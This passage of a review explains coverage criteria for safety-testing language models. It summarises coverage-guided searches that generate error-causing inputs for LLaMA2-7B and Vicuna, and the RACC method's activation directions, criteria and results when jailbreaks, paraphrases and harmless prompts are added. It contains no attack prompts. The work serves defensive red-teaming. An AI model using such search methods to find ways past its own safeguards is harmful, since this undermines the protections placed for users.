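Xie and colleagues report larger gains. On average across four datasets, 76% of the tests from their coverage-guided searches caused an error in LLaMA2-7B, compared with 57% for the other methods. For Vicuna, another chatbot, the rates were 49% and 43%. These rates depend on the judges, and on whether a question with words missing still has the answer the judge expects.

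Both results are more favourable to coverage than Harel-Canada and colleagues' finding that attacks on image classifiers succeeded less often when they also optimised for higher coverage. But the experiments differ, because those attacks had to balance success against coverage, while these searches use coverage only to choose the next seed.

### RACC: coverage of safety concepts

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that most of a language model's activations have nothing to do with safety and only add noise to a coverage score. They measure coverage along directions in the model's activations that they associate with safety concepts:

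1. **Calibration.** They choose 100 harmful requests, balanced across categories such as violence, harassment and self-harm.
2. **Recording.** They run these requests through the model and record the activations in four of its middle layers.
3. **Directions.** For each layer, they use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and keep the first 64.
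4. **Scoring.** They measure how far each new prompt's activations lie along each direction.
5. **Coverage.** They apply six criteria to these scores and average the results over the four layers.

If a(x) is the prompt's activation trace in one layer, m the average trace of the calibration requests and v(j) the j-th direction, then:

score of x on direction j = v(j) · (a(x) − m)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a layer has two neurons, m is (1, 1) and a direction is (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with the trace (6, 6) scores 0.6 × (6 − 1) + 0.8 × (6 − 1) = 7. The simplest of the six criteria counts a direction as covered if some prompt scores above 5, so this prompt covers the direction.

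Two more criteria adapt top-k and k-multisection coverage to directions. The other three are based on combinations. One measures which pairs of directions a single prompt activates, another measures which of 32 clusters of calibration requests the test prompts fall into, and the third measures which of those clusters have a test prompt far from their centre.

Many of the directions seem to have a meaning. On one model, the requests that scored highest on the fourth direction were about making weapons, and those that scored highest on the ninth were about self-harm. But all the calibration requests are harmful, so the analysis finds the main ways harmful requests differ from each other, not how they differ from harmless ones. In the paper's case study, the prompt that covered the most pairs of directions was an apparently innocent question about protecting user data from hackers.

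### Invalid and repetitive prompts

Wei and colleagues want a safety criterion under which coverage rises when successful jailbreaks are added to a test suite, but not when paraphrases or harmless requests (which they call "invalid" prompts) are added. They tested whether criteria behave this way on three models with about 7 billion parameters each, using two collections of harmful requests, SorryBench and ORBench. The table shows the average change in coverage when they added each type of prompt to a suite of harmful requests. The "neuron-level" columns average five older criteria.

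| Change in coverage (%) | SorryBench, RACC | SorryBench, neuron-level | ORBench, RACC | ORBench, neuron-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.8 | +8.8 | +11.0 | +7.9 |
| Paraphrases | +1.7 | +7.8 | +6.7 | +21.7 |
| Harmless requests | +0.8 | +21.6 | +2.7 | +43.3 |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7 | +9.6 | +17.9 | +12.9 |

Harmless requests raised the neuron-level average the most and RACC the least. Replacing some of the harmful requests with harmless ones lowered RACC by 4.9% on SorryBench and 9.6% on ORBench, but raised the neuron-level average by 16.8% and 30.4%. The rise in the neuron-level average resembles the results for images, where inputs unlike the rest of the suite raised coverage whether or not they were relevant to the task.

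RACC's advantage lies mostly in ignoring inputs that shouldn't raise coverage. The neuron-level average also rose more with successful jailbreaks than with other harmful requests, and on SorryBench it rose more than RACC did. RACC only partly ignores repetition, since paraphrases of ORBench requests raised it by more than half as much as new requests did. The older criteria were also at a disadvantage because neuron coverage started at 99% to 100% and had almost no room to rise, so most of the movement in the average came from the others.

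RACC had a clearer advantage in a practical test. Wei and colleagues made pools of candidate prompts in which half were paraphrases or harmless requests, and used coverage to choose half of each pool. On SorryBench, 70% of the prompts that RACC selected were useful. The neuron-level criteria averaged 25%, which is worse than the roughly 50% expected from random selection.

### Text from a different source

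Neither of the 2026 studies tests whether coverage predicts how well a model will handle data from a new source. Ren and colleagues measured the neurons' ranges on the same datasets that supplied the test inputs, and their altered texts are artificial. Wei and colleagues took the calibration requests and the harmful test requests from the same collection. The harmless requests came from elsewhere, but they were used only to check that RACC ignored them. The team had two collections of harmful requests, so they could have calibrated RACC on one and tested it on the other.

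Their closest experiment calibrated RACC on two of ORBench's ten categories of harm and compared three suites of 100 requests, each drawn from two categories. Compared with the suite whose categories were both in the calibration set, RACC was 10% lower for the suite with only one of them in the set and 25% lower for the suite with neither. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts, and it probably does. But it also means that a suite scores lower for testing a kind of harm that was missing from the calibration set, and new kinds of harm are what a tester most needs to cover after a shift. Input Distribution Coverage has a similar weakness when its filter rejects photographs taken in fog.

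The two studies also do not retrain models on prompts that raise coverage, or check whether test suites with higher coverage lead to models that make fewer errors, so the image-model results on retraining and robustness remain untested for language models. Outsiders could run such experiments only on models with published weights, because every criterion here requires access to the activations. The largest model in these studies has 27 billion parameters.
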